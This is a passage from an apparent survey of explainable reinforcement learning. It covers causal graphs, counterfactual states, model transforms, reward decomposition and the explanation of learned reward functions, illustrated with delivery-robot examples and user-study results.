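A single forced action often changes little, because the agent can return to its original course. When researchers selected decisions by the gap between the two actions' Q-values, the two resulting paths were almost identical. *TalkToAgent* (2025) lets users ask about larger changes. They can describe a different style of behaviour or replace the whole policy with another rule, such as an on-off controller.

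The outcomes in COViz come from the simulator, so, like predictions from any separate model, they may differ from what the agent itself expects.

### Chains of causes

A video also leaves the user to work out the steps between an action and its result. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) puts these steps into a graph called an action influence model. Its nodes are quantities in the environment, and each arrow belongs to an action. In the paper's example, the strategy game StarCraft II, the number of army units depends on the numbers of supply depots and barracks, but only when the agent trains soldiers. An equation gives the size of each effect.

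The researchers draw the arrows by hand, then estimate the equations by regression on the agent's stored experience. To answer a "why" question, the method follows the arrows from the action to the rewards and reports the first and last links. For a "why not" question, it compares this chain with the chain for the other action and reports the differences. For example, when a user asks why the agent did not build barracks, the answer is that supply depots are more desirable at this point, because the agent has too few of them and its goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings.

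In one study, 120 people watched a StarCraft II agent, asked questions about its actions, and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. Each correct prediction scored 2 points, and "I don't know" scored 1. People who received causal explanations averaged 10.9 out of 16, which was significantly higher than the 8.5 averaged by people who received no explanations and the 9.0 averaged by those told only which variable an action was likely to increase. Since very few people chose "I don't know", the gain over no explanation is about one more correct prediction in eight. People who received explanations based on a more detailed version of the causal graph averaged 10.2, which was not significantly better than no explanation.

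Trust did not rise significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need to interact more with the agent, or that it was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the second suggestion is right, it is good that trust did not rise significantly.

### From good reasons to the agent's reasons

The same researchers describe a serious weakness of this method in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The equations model the environment, so the explanation shows why an action would be good, which may not be why the agent chose it.

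They therefore add a decision tree, trained on records of states and actions to imitate the policy. To answer "why not?", the method slightly changes the values in the tree's conditions until the tree picks the other action. In one example, the agent has three barracks and builds a supply depot, but the tree would pick building barracks if the agent had fewer than two. The user learns a condition under which the agent would act differently, but only if the tree matches the policy. The tree predicted 97% of the StarCraft II agent's actions, but only 68% of a simulated two-legged walker's.

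The second addition is a prediction of the later action that the present one makes possible. When 30 people wrote a total of 240 explanations of an agent's behaviour, they often mentioned such later actions, saying, for example, that the agent builds barracks so that it can train soldiers. A neural network learns these connections from past sequences. The explanation can then add that the agent trains soldiers to attack.

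The researchers tested these "distal" explanations with 90 people in three scenarios built with StarCraft II. Each person received a different kind of explanation in each scenario. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal chain | Distal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 50% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

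For causal chains in the fighting scenario, the paper reports 50% in one comparison and 53% in another. Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal chains only in the building task. The researchers do not give a definite reason. One likely reason is that participants in the building task had to choose their own next action instead of predicting the agent's. Someone who has to support a partner benefits directly from knowing what the partner is preparing to do.

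### Learning the arrows from data

Both methods need a graph drawn by hand, which becomes impractical in large environments. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) learns the graph's arrows from recordings of a trained agent. Its main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which the agent controls a blue team fighting a red one. Experts choose the quantities in the graph, which here are the numbers of units of each type on each side.

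For every pair of quantities, the method fits a statistical model that predicts the next change in one from the other and from everything else in the graph. It then uses the model to make two predictions, one with the possible cause at its average value and one with the cause a standard deviation higher, and takes the difference as the effect. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign. A global graph summarises all the recorded games, while a local graph shows the effects in one state.

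Zhang and colleagues tested the graphs by using them to predict the agents' actions. The graphs' predictions were right 86% of the time in a small version of MicroRTS, compared with 80% for a decision tree. In CartPole, the decision tree was right 94% of the time, compared with 91% for the graphs.

Eight experienced players of strategy games then tried the system. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the local graphs 4.63 for helping them understand the agents, 4.50 for satisfaction and 4.38 for containing enough information. The global graphs scored 4.50, 4.00 and 3.75. Three statements about trust in the local graphs scored between 4.00 and 4.75. The players did not rate any other kind of explanation, so the scores do not show that causal graphs are better than the alternatives.

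They also answered prediction questions, and got 8 of 8 right with the local graph and 4 of 8 right with a display of how much each feature contributed to the agent's decision. If each player answered one question with each display, as these totals suggest, four players did better with the graph and none did worse. Four differences in the same direction would occur by chance one time in eight. One question was which type of blue unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. Players can answer it by following the graph's arrows from "red Heavy", so it partly tests whether they can read the graph. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory.

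### When an arrow stands for a cause

In this example, the delivery robot described earlier still crashes on 70% of trips when the floor is wet and 10% when it is dry, but its speed makes no difference. Half of all trips are wet, and the robot drives slowly on 90% of wet trips and 10% of dry ones. It therefore crashes on 64% of its slow trips and 16% of its fast ones. A graph that leaves out the floor's wetness would contain an arrow from slow driving to crashes, and an owner who trusted that graph would make the robot drive faster. Wetness is a confounder, a common cause of slow driving and crashes.

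If the graph includes how wet the floor is, the method can compare slow and fast trips on equally wet floors, and the arrow disappears. A learned arrow therefore supports a causal claim only if the data include every important confounder. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption and justify it by saying that their graph contains all the relevant variables. They also added elapsed game time, because many things happen at similar stages of play without causing one another. But the MicroRTS graph counts units and omits their positions and health. If an enemy attack near the base both killed workers and led the agent to build long-range units, the graph could wrongly show that losing workers caused the agent to build those units.

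The data must also include different actions taken under the same conditions. If the robot drove slowly on every wet trip and fast on every dry one, nobody could separate the effect of speed from that of the floor. Trained agents often produce such data, because many policies always choose the same action in the same state. A statistical model will still give an estimate, but only by extrapolating from other situations.

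A variable can predict an outcome quite well without causing it, as the robot's speed does with crashes in the example. The graph's 86% accuracy therefore shows that it summarises the agent's behaviour in recorded games, not that its arrows are causes. Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour, not as a record of the agent's internal reasoning. The agent also played against only one program, so the arrows may change with a different opponent.

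A missing arrow is also weak evidence that one thing doesn't affect another. Under the rules of MicroRTS, barracks produce heavy units and bases produce workers. But when Zhang and colleagues raised their threshold from 90% to the usual 95%, they lost the arrows from red barracks to red heavy units and from blue bases to blue workers. At 99%, they also lost the pair of arrows showing that blue heavy and long-range units reduce each other's numbers. One of the experts had thought this pair was a contradiction until the experimenter explained that it represented a trade-off in production.

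An arrow that comes from known rules, like many of those in the hand-drawn StarCraft II graph, doesn't have these problems, though the estimated size of its effect may still have them. For other arrows, the best test is an experiment. A developer can make the robot choose its speed at random, or restart a simulator from the same state with a different action, as COViz does. Zhang and colleagues tried one such change in a single game, producing more blue heavy units. One of these destroyed a red heavy unit, as the graph had predicted, but one game is not enough to establish an average effect.

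### Generating a state in which the agent would act differently

A user who wants the agent to behave differently needs to know what it is responding to. Some methods look for a state similar to the current one in which the agent would choose the action the user wants. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied such methods only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

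The reverse world model of Singh and colleagues produces this state as an image. It takes the user's action and the next state that the agent's forward world model predicts for that action, and generates a state that could have come before the predicted one. The user sees the generated state next to the real one.

Both models learn from the sequences of images and actions that the agent stores. The forward model learns to predict each image from the one before it. For the reverse model, Singh and colleagues copy the sequences, remove the rewards and reverse the order. They also shift the actions by one place, so that each image is paired with the action that led to it. The reverse model learns to predict the previous image.

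It might seem that this procedure would simply return the state that the agent was in. The generated state can differ because the reverse model has learned from the agent's own behaviour. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an earlier state s, given the action a and the next state s′, is

P(s | s′, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s) × P(s),

where π(a | s) is how often the agent chose a in state s during training and P(s) is how often it was in s. The reverse model therefore favours familiar states in which the agent tended to choose the action. This is a tendency and not a guarantee. A developer could run the policy on the generated state to see whether it picks the user's action, but Singh and colleagues report no such check.

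### Finding out why a robot can't make coffee

Singh and colleagues tested the images with 70 people recruited online. Each participant watched four videos of a simulated robot trying to make coffee from unusual ingredients such as lava, so that they could not guess the recipe from common sense. The researchers had trained an agent in each kitchen and then made one change. They removed, moved, or blocked an object that the recipe needed, or removed one that it did not need. The agent then failed or took a roundabout route.

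All 70 participants saw the video and four snapshots from it. With each snapshot, the 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated image of what the agent would have needed to see. Participants gave a diagnosis by picking one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| What had changed | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
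|---|---|---|
| Needed object moved | 86.49% | 33.33% |
| Needed object removed | 83.78% | 42.42% |
| Needed object blocked | 62.16% | 27.27% |
| Unneeded object removed | 27.03% | 3.03% |
| **All four** | **64.86%** | **26.52%** |

The difference was statistically significant in every scenario. The last scenario was the hardest because nothing in the recipe points to the missing object. The agent had come to depend on something irrelevant to the task, which a user can hardly guess from watching it. Explanations are most needed in such cases, but only 10 of the 37 people shown images found the cause, compared with 1 of the 33 who saw none.

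The explanation group was also more satisfied with the error reports, trusted the agent more and reported a lower mental workload. All three differences were significant. Participants took about as long with the images (3.55 minutes per scenario) as without them (3.68 minutes).

These effects are large, but the experiment favoured the method. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted each agent by training it in a kitchen that never changed, so that a small change would make it fail. The reverse model learned from the same experience, so its images were likely to resemble the original kitchen, and participants could find the fault by comparing two pictures. If an agent were trained in many kitchens, the reverse model would have no single arrangement of objects to reproduce, and its images might be harder to interpret.

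The comparison group received nothing in place of the generated images. An ordinary photograph of the original kitchen might have helped just as much, without requiring a reverse world model. Giving one group such photographs could show how much of the improvement came from the explanation and how much from having a reference picture.

The rise in trust doesn't show that trust became better calibrated. Both groups watched the same agents perform badly, and the images did not make the agents more reliable. Someone who understands why a robot fails may be right to rely on it in an unchanged kitchen, but should rely on it less after the kitchen changes. The questionnaire measured trust in general, so it can't show whether participants made this distinction.

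Singh and colleagues hope users will learn to control an agent by rearranging its surroundings, but they did not test this. Participants only chose a diagnosis from lists. To test whether users do learn this, the researchers would have to let them put an object back or clear the way to it, and then run the agent again.

### Changing the model instead of the scene

An image can show only visible differences. A picture of the short corridor without its carpet would explain Robot B's route well. Robot A would change its route if the crash probability were lower, which a picture can't show.

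*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that searches for the smallest change to the formal model of the environment that would make the agent behave as the user expected. In the paper's example, a user expects a taxi to drive straight to its passenger, but it goes somewhere else first. The method lets the taxi pass through walls and retrains it, but it still takes the detour. The method then removes the need for fuel and retrains the taxi again, and this time it drives straight to the passenger. The explanation is that the user probably did not know the taxi needed fuel.

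The same approach can distinguish the two delivery robots. Finkelstein and colleagues use one change that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. Applying it to the robots' models removes the crash. The short corridor is then worth 8 to Robot A, which switches to it, but 0 to Robot B, which still avoids the carpet. Robot B switches only if the developer deletes the carpet penalty. The framework allows such a change to the reward, although the experiments concentrated on changes to states and actions.

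The search can take a lot of computation, because the method may have to retrain the agent for every combination of changes. Finkelstein and colleagues limited the combinations to three changes, reused earlier training and tested related changes as a group. In one of their 12 environments, these shortcuts reduced the time to less than a seventh. The "users" were simulated observers who knew only part of the environment, so the experiments show that the search can find a suitable change but didn't test whether people understand it.

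Retraining can also mislead the developer when the agent's learned transition model is wrong. If Robot A retrains in the real building, where the crash rate is 0.05, it may learn that the short corridor is safe, whatever change the developer is testing. The developer would then credit the change with an effect that came from the new experience. To check for this, the developer should retrain the robot in the unchanged building before trying any changes and see whether it still takes the detour.

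## How parts of the reward function shape the agent's choices

Robot B takes the long route because its carpet penalty is 8. A developer who wants some protection for the carpet would rather reduce the penalty than delete it, and needs to know how far to reduce it.

### What a reward weight does to behaviour

At a crash probability of 0.05, the short corridor is worth 7 − c, where c is the carpet penalty, and the long one is worth 4. The robot therefore takes the short corridor unless c exceeds 3. A developer who tried penalties of 4, 6 and 8 would see the robot take the long corridor each time and might conclude that the penalty doesn't matter.

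Only the relative sizes of the rewards matter, so the developer could also make Robot B take the short corridor by raising the penalty for each step. With a penalty of k per step, the short corridor is worth 1 − 2k to Robot B and the long one 10 − 6k, so the robot switches once k exceeds 2.25. But at that penalty both routes are worth less than zero, and a robot that could stay where it is would stop delivering parcels.

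How often the agent can collect a reward matters as much as the reward's size. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play Pac-Man with a reward of 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and 20 to 160 for a ghost. The agent that learned from these rewards without further weighting still concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many. The researchers watched each agent's actions and Q-values over several full games to find out what it preferred.

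Even practitioners find it hard to judge a reward function by reading it. In the user study in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), they had to select the reward functions that would improve an agent's policy. Those who saw only the functions succeeded 65% of the time on average, and more than half of them did no better than random choice. When each function also came with an alignment score, the average rose to 93%.

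### Splitting the Q-value into named parts

Reward decomposition shows how much each kind of reward contributes to a decision. Erwig, Fern and colleagues proposed it as a form of explanation in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (2018), and Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues developed it in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019). The designer divides the reward into named parts, such as delivery, crash, time and carpet. The agent then learns a separate Q-value Q_c for each part c, and these add up to the ordinary one:

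Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).

After each action, the agent observes a separate reward r_c for every part. It finds the action m with the highest total Q-value in the next state s′, and uses that same action to update all the parts:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′, m) − Q_c(s, a) ].

Adding up these updates gives the ordinary Q-learning update, so an agent that stores its values in a table learns the same policy as it would without the split. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that each part also converges to its correct value under the best policy. They also describe a version for neural networks, but the proof doesn't cover it. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan and Archer (2022) extend the idea to actor-critic algorithms, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. Their agent performed about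 as well as one without the split.

To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, the method subtracts each part of one action's expected reward from the same part of the other's and draws the differences as bars. Juozapaitis and colleagues call this a reward difference explanation. The table gives this explanation for the two delivery robots.

| Part | Robot A: short | Robot A: long | Robot A: long − short | Robot B: short | Robot B: long | Robot B: long − short |
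|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 6 | 10 | 4 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Crash | −4 | 0 | 4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Time | −2 | −6 | −4 | −2 | −6 | −4 |
| Carpet | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 | 0 | 8 |
| **Total** | **0** | **4** | **4** | **−1** | **4** | **5** |

The robots take the same route, but an owner can see from the differences that only Robot B is avoiding the carpet.

### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

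An owner can read four bars at once, but a reward function may have many more parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward function has over ten parts. They therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the most important reasons. It contains the fewest advantages of the chosen action that together exceed d, the sum of all the action's disadvantages. The method finds them by adding advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds d.

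The long route's only disadvantage is time, so d is 4 for both robots. For Robot B, carpet contributes 8, which exceeds d, so the explanation needs only carpet. For Robot A, delivery contributes 4, which does not exceed d, so the explanation needs both delivery and crash.

A second list contains the disadvantages that make all of these advantages necessary. The method leaves out the smallest advantage in the first list, adds up the rest to get v, and looks for the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds v. For Robot B, v is 0, and the time disadvantage alone exceeds it. For Robot A, v is 4. The time disadvantage is also 4, which doesn't exceed v, so no set qualifies and there is no second list.

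Robot A's explanation is also unstable. If the crash probability in its model were 0.41 instead of 0.40, delivery and crash would contribute 4.1 each, and either alone would be enough. The method breaks ties alphabetically, so the owner would read about the crash but not the lost delivery, although the robot's reasons had hardly changed.

Erwig and colleagues tested how short such explanations are in a small grid world, where an agent collects fruit and may be struck by lightning. The reward had nine parts, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. In the vast majority of comparisons between two actions, a single part was enough to explain the agent's preference. In one case, the agent preferred moving right to moving left because one fruit contributed an advantage of 0.14, more than the combined disadvantages of about 0.12.

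### A probability and a penalty in one bar

Robot A's expected crash penalty of 4 is a crash probability of 0.4 times a penalty of 10. A probability of 0.05 and a penalty of 80 would produce the same crash bar. The owner should ask whether the probability is too high in the first case and whether the penalty is too large in the second.

A developer who guesses wrong may make a change that has no effect. If the developer blamed the penalty and reduced it to zero, Robot A would still value the short corridor at 4 (6 for delivery minus 2 for time), which is no higher than its value for the long one.

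An attentive owner can use the delivery bars of 10 and 6 as a clue to whether a crash is likely or heavily penalised, but only because a crash prevents the delivery. If a crash merely scratched the robot, the delivery bars would be equal and the owner couldn't tell which it was.

The developer should therefore also show event probabilities, taken from a belief map or forecasts like those for the taxi. Robot A's crash bar would then be labeled "0.4 × −10 = −4", and the owner could question each number separately. For the Pac-Man agent, expected counts would show that the large bar for normal pills comes from many small rewards.

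### Bars that misdescribe the agent's future

The update rule uses the same next action for all the parts. Without this, the bars can be badly wrong. The Hybrid Reward Architecture, which other researchers designed to speed up learning, instead updates each part as if the agent will go on to do whatever is best for that part alone.

Juozapaitis and colleagues show the result in a grid world with cliffs, gold and a treasure. The agent stands directly below the treasure, which is worth 15 and ends the game, but it keeps walking into a wall until time runs out. The treasure part counts the treasure the agent could still take after walking into the wall, and the gold part counts the gold it could collect first. The total includes both, so the agent prefers any move that postpones the treasure, and it ends up with neither. The bars show an observer why the agent makes this mistake, but not what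 it will actually collect.

SARSA, another learning method, causes a smaller error. It learns the value of the policy that the agent follows during training, including the random actions the agent takes to explore. The bars therefore include accidents that the trained agent would not have, because it no longer explores.

Developers can use the parts of a reward function to find faults in an agent. In a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that some parts containing only penalties had large positive Q-values, which is impossible. They traced the error to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. For agents that landed well, bar charts showed that shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, determined most decisions. Near the landing pad, these agents chose their actions mainly because of the rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad,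 and the penalty for crashing had little influence. MacGlashan and Archer measure such effects with an "influence" score for each part of the reward, which they use to find and correct problems in an agent's design.

### Reward bars and saliency maps

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people who had no training in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects 14 times. They predicted each target before seeing the agent's choice. One group saw reward bars with six parts, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game state that most affected the agent's Q-values. A third saw both, and a control group saw neither.

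At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions. Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). All participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also scored significantly higher as a pooled group than those who didn't (p = 0.012). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bars, because half of the conditions with bars also included saliency maps.

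The scoring may also have favoured the bars. Participants earned a quarter of the marks for each of four basic ideas, including that the agent tries to maximise its score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the bars, which the researchers had introduced as the AI's prediction of its future score. Some of them may simply have remembered the introduction.

Stronger evidence comes from eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars. They noticed that the agent expected large penalties for hitting its own side, even though it never attacked a friendly object when it had another option. Anderson and colleagues had trained the agent with SARSA, and it had sometimes hit friendly objects by accident during training. The participants had found an error in the agent's expectations that its behaviour didn't show. Such explanations are meant to reveal errors like this, but most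 people who saw the bars didn't notice it.

The explanations did not consistently help people predict the agent's next target. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did no better than guessing. Everyone who had seen only reward bars got one of these decisions wrong. At three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people need different explanations in different situations, and that too much information can overwhelm them.

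### Reward bars and summaries of behaviour

Septon and colleagues combined reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects the states in which the agent's choice of action makes the most difference. They ran one study with a simulated motorway (127 people after screening) and one with Pac-Man (159 people). Each participant saw either the selected states or a random sample of the states the agent encountered, with or without reward bars.

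The agents differed only in the weights of their rewards. On the motorway, for example, "Fast and Furious" received 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for driving in the right-hand lane, while "The Good Citizen" received 1, 3 and 8. For each pair of rewards, participants had to say which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent.

Reward bars significantly improved participants' answers in both studies. The selected states helped only in Pac-Man, and only when participants saw no bars. Showing the states along with the bars did not significantly improve answers overall in either study.

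Septon and colleagues report smaller benefits when an agent's preferences were close. For Fast and Furious, participants were right 55% of the time with bars and selected states, 44% with bars and random states, 26% with selected states alone and 18% with random states alone. The first two figures have overlapping confidence intervals, so they are weak evidence for combining bars with selected states. For the Pac-Man agent that preferred ghosts, participants in the best condition were right 31% of the time, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

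Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task was unusually easy to answer from reward bars. They had determined the Pac-Man agents' preferences partly from the same Q-values that the bars displayed, so participants with bars could often read off the answer. The bars also came with still images, while the other participants watched videos. The researchers used the Hybrid Reward Architecture, so the parts added up to the Q-values that determined the agent's choice, but they may have been inaccurate predictions of the reward it would go on to collect.

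Participants who saw reward bars gave better answers than those who saw selected videos, but they were no more confident or satisfied. Later motorway experiments by Amitai and colleagues added the outcomes of alternative actions to the reward bars, and this combination worked better than the bars alone.

### Influences along two paths

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent as it is and train a separate model for each source of reward. These models, called influence predictors, learn from the agent's experience during its training:

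U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. The absolute value turns a penalty into something worth collecting. A predictor for stairs, for instance, estimates how much an agent would collect if it headed for the stairs on purpose. A high value therefore means that the stairs are close or easy to reach, not that the agent expects to fall. In the researchers' grid-world experiment γ was 0.5, so the influence halves with each additional move.

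When a user asks why the agent did not take another route, the method simulates both routes and compares the average influences along them. A template turns the result into a sentence, for example that going down passes through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles, so going up "feels safer". This sentence would mislead the user if the agent could walk past the obstacles without risk of touching them.

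To check whether the predictors match the agent, Alabdulkarim and colleagues added up the positive influences, subtracted the negative ones and picked the action with the highest result. This action matched the agent's 72% of the time in the grid world, and 83% of the time in the states with stronger influences, which made up at least a fifth of the environment.

In the first user study, 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down to reach a goal. Some of the coloured objects on the way were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. After one practice round, 86% of those who saw these explanations got both remaining predictions right, compared with 67% of those who saw average Q-values, 63% of those who saw a heatmap of values and 55% of those who saw no explanation. Only the difference from the group with no explanation was statistically significant.

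The second study used Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools until it can mine a diamond. The researchers replaced the game's pictures with unrelated ones so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about Minecraft. Each of the 96 participants made one prediction before seeing an explanation and another afterwards.

| Explanation | Correct before | Correct after |
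|---|---|---|
| Influences in words | 41% | 72% |
| The agent's value for each option | 28% | 28% |
| None | 38% | 34% |

People who read about the influences were also significantly better at ranking them by importance. But the correct prediction was the option tied to the strongest influence, and the explanation had just listed the strongest influences by name, while the other groups saw only numbers or nothing. The results show that people can use the names of reward sources to anticipate an agent's actions in an unfamiliar world. Neither study included ordinary reward bars with the same names, so the results don't show whether influence predictors are better. Trust did not improve in either study.

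### Choosing and naming the parts

All these methods depend on how the designer divides the reward. Erwig and colleagues have programmers label each reward in the code before training, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues need a short description of every reward source for their sentences. An agent trained on a single total reward has no separate values to display.

*TalkToAgent* avoids this when the reward code and a simulator are available. A language model rewrites the reward function's code so that it returns named parts, and the system runs the trained policy in the simulator to estimate how much of each part the agent will receive, without retraining the agent. However, as with any separate model, the bars depend on the simulator's probabilities rather than the agent's own, so Robot A's bars could favour the route the robot avoids.

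A poor division can hide the agent's main reason even if every number is correct. Suppose the designer of Robot B combines time and carpet into one part called "driving costs". These costs are 10 for the short corridor and 6 for the long one, so the long route has an advantage of 4, plus advantages of 0.5 each for delivery and crash. Because the long route now has no disadvantages, the minimal sufficient explanation is empty, which according to Juozapaitis and colleagues means that the agent considers the long route better in all respects. The owner would not learn that the robot is giving up time to spare the carpet.

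Dividing the reward too finely causes a different problem. If the designer gave each half of the carpet its own penalty of 4, neither half alone would outweigh the time, and Robot B would seem to have two reasons instead of one. The number of reasons in an explanation therefore depends partly on how the designer divides the reward, and is a poor measure of how complicated the agent's decision was.

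The reward itself may also leave out what the user wants to know. One robot mentioned earlier behaves like Robot A, but its only reward is −4 for entering the short corridor. Its explanation would have a single bar, "entering the corridor: −4". That bar would describe the robot's reward accurately, but the owner would learn nothing from it about crashes. Shaping rewards can have the same effect. The lander's bars were mostly about speed and distance, even though the designers cared about a safe landing.

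The names of reward terms can also mislead. If the designer called Robot B's carpet penalty "floor safety", an owner would probably think the robot was avoiding an accident. Training would not reveal the mistake, because the agent learns only from the numbers.

Septon and colleagues suggest asking users which parts of the reward they would recognise and dividing it accordingly. But users can only ask for parts they can think of. An owner who doesn't know about the carpet penalty would ask for delivery, crashes and time, so the designer should add a fourth bar for everything else. For Robot B, that bar would show a difference of 8, the largest of the four, and prompt the owner to ask what it included.

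## Explaining a reward function that was itself learned

A designer set Robot B's carpet penalty to 8. Many robots instead estimate such numbers from people's demonstrations or choices. The developer can still read the estimates, but nothing in the code shows whether they match what the owner wants. An explanation of a learned reward function should therefore help users predict what the agent will do and find where the reward differs from what they want.

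### From demonstrations and choices to reward weights

The learning algorithm often starts from a list of features of a path τ, such as its number of steps or the length of carpet it crosses. The reward is a weighted sum of these features,

R(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + …,

where φᵢ(τ) is the amount of feature i and θᵢ is its weight. The algorithm knows the features and has to find the weights.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates the task, for example by guiding a robot's arm. The algorithm assumes that people show better paths exponentially more often,

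P(τ) ∝ exp(β R(τ)),

where β measures how consistently the person acts on the reward. It then looks for the weights that make the observed demonstrations most probable.

Comparisons demand less of people, who only see two paths and pick one. The usual model of their choices is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

Under this model, people choose the better of two paths 73% of the time when it is better by 1 point, and 98% of the time when it is better by 4 points. If an owner picks the long route over the short one in 73 of 100 comparisons, the algorithm estimates that the long route is worth 1 point more to the owner.

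### Features that the teacher neglected

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the demonstrations pass the laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or does care but was too busy with the cup to show it.

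To describe this problem, they give each feature its own β:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …).

The demonstrations depend only on the product of βᵢ and the weight θᵢ, so a weight of 1 with a β of 1 fits as well as a weight of 2 with a β of 0.5. If β is zero for the laptop, any weight fits. Most algorithms assume the same β for all features, so they treat the neglect as indifference and give the laptop a weight near zero.

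The robot's behaviour in training doesn't reveal the mistake, because a robot that ignores the laptop behaves much like its teacher did. The mistake also stays hidden if the laptop was at the edge of the table in every demonstration and no path came near it. The owner discovers the mistake when someone moves the laptop to the middle of the table.

### Equivalent rewards that rank fragments differently

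A learned reward can also look wrong when it is harmless, because it may differ from the intended reward only in the way Rawat and Rust describe for equivalent rewards. The difference is a term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), added to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ(s) is the potential of state s. Designers add such a term on purpose to speed up training, which they call potential-based shaping, but a learned reward may contain one that nobody put there.

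Suppose a robot collects parcels in a warehouse, its rewards are not discounted, and we compare two trip fragments that begin in the same place. Fragment A earns 5 and ends in a storeroom. Fragment B earns 4 and ends beside the lift. The potential is 3 beside the lift and 0 at the start, in the storeroom and at the end of the trip. Shaping changes a fragment's total by the potential at its end minus the potential at its start. The potentials of the states in between cancel, because the robot gains each one on arrival and loses it on leaving. Suppose the robot can then earn 4 more from the storeroom or 3 more from the lift.

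| | Trip through the storeroom (A) | Trip past the lift (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment, original reward | 5 | 4 |
| Fragment, shaped reward | 5 | 7 |
| Rest of the trip, original reward | 4 | 3 |
| Rest of the trip, shaped reward | 4 | 0 |
| **Whole trip, either reward** | **9** | **7** |

The robot chooses the storeroom under both rewards, but a user who compares only the fragments under the shaped reward would conclude that it prefers the lift. Comparing only the fragments under the original reward can mislead in the same way. If the rest of the trip from the lift earned 6, the robot would go past the lift for a total of 10, but fragment A would still look better.

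A developer can avoid this by adding the agent's estimate of its future reward to each fragment's reward. In the table, this gives totals of 9 and 7 whichever reward the agent has learned.

Comparisons of trip fragments can reveal the potential, but demonstrations of complete trips can't, because the potential changes the total reward of every trip from the same start by the same amount. People who judge only what happens within each fragment should prefer A 73% of the time under the original reward and 12% of the time under the shaped one. But someone may prefer B because it ends beside the lift, and that answer counts as evidence for the shaped reward even if the person has no interest in lifts.

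### Counterfactual trajectories

Many learned rewards are neural networks, which have no short list of weights to show. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, explain such a network by pairing part of a path that the agent took with an alternative from the same starting state, and showing the average reward per step for both. In their illustration, a car that drives straight receives 4 and a car that swerves receives 2, so the user can guess that the reward function penalises swerving.

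One example proves little, since the network might be responding to the distance from the kerb. The choice of pairs therefore matters, and Wehner and colleagues score each candidate on six criteria from research on explanation. They scale each score to between 0 and 1, multiply it by a weight, and add the six results. The table includes the weights that worked best in their test.

| Criterion | A pair scores higher if | Best weight found |
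|---|---|---|
| Validity | the two rewards differ more | 0.98 |
| Proximity | the two fragments are more alike | 0.98 |
| Sparsity | the fragments are shorter | 0.85 |
| Diversity | it differs from the pairs already shown | 0.58 |
| State importance | it starts where the policy strongly favours some actions | 0.53 |
| Realisticness | the alternative earns more than the original | 0.30 |

(The formula printed for state importance has the wrong sign, so it is highest where the policy is undecided.) Realisticness treats higher reward as a sign that a trained agent might really behave that way. This can conflict with validity. The swerving car's 2-point difference from the original raises validity, but the car earns less, which lowers realisticness.

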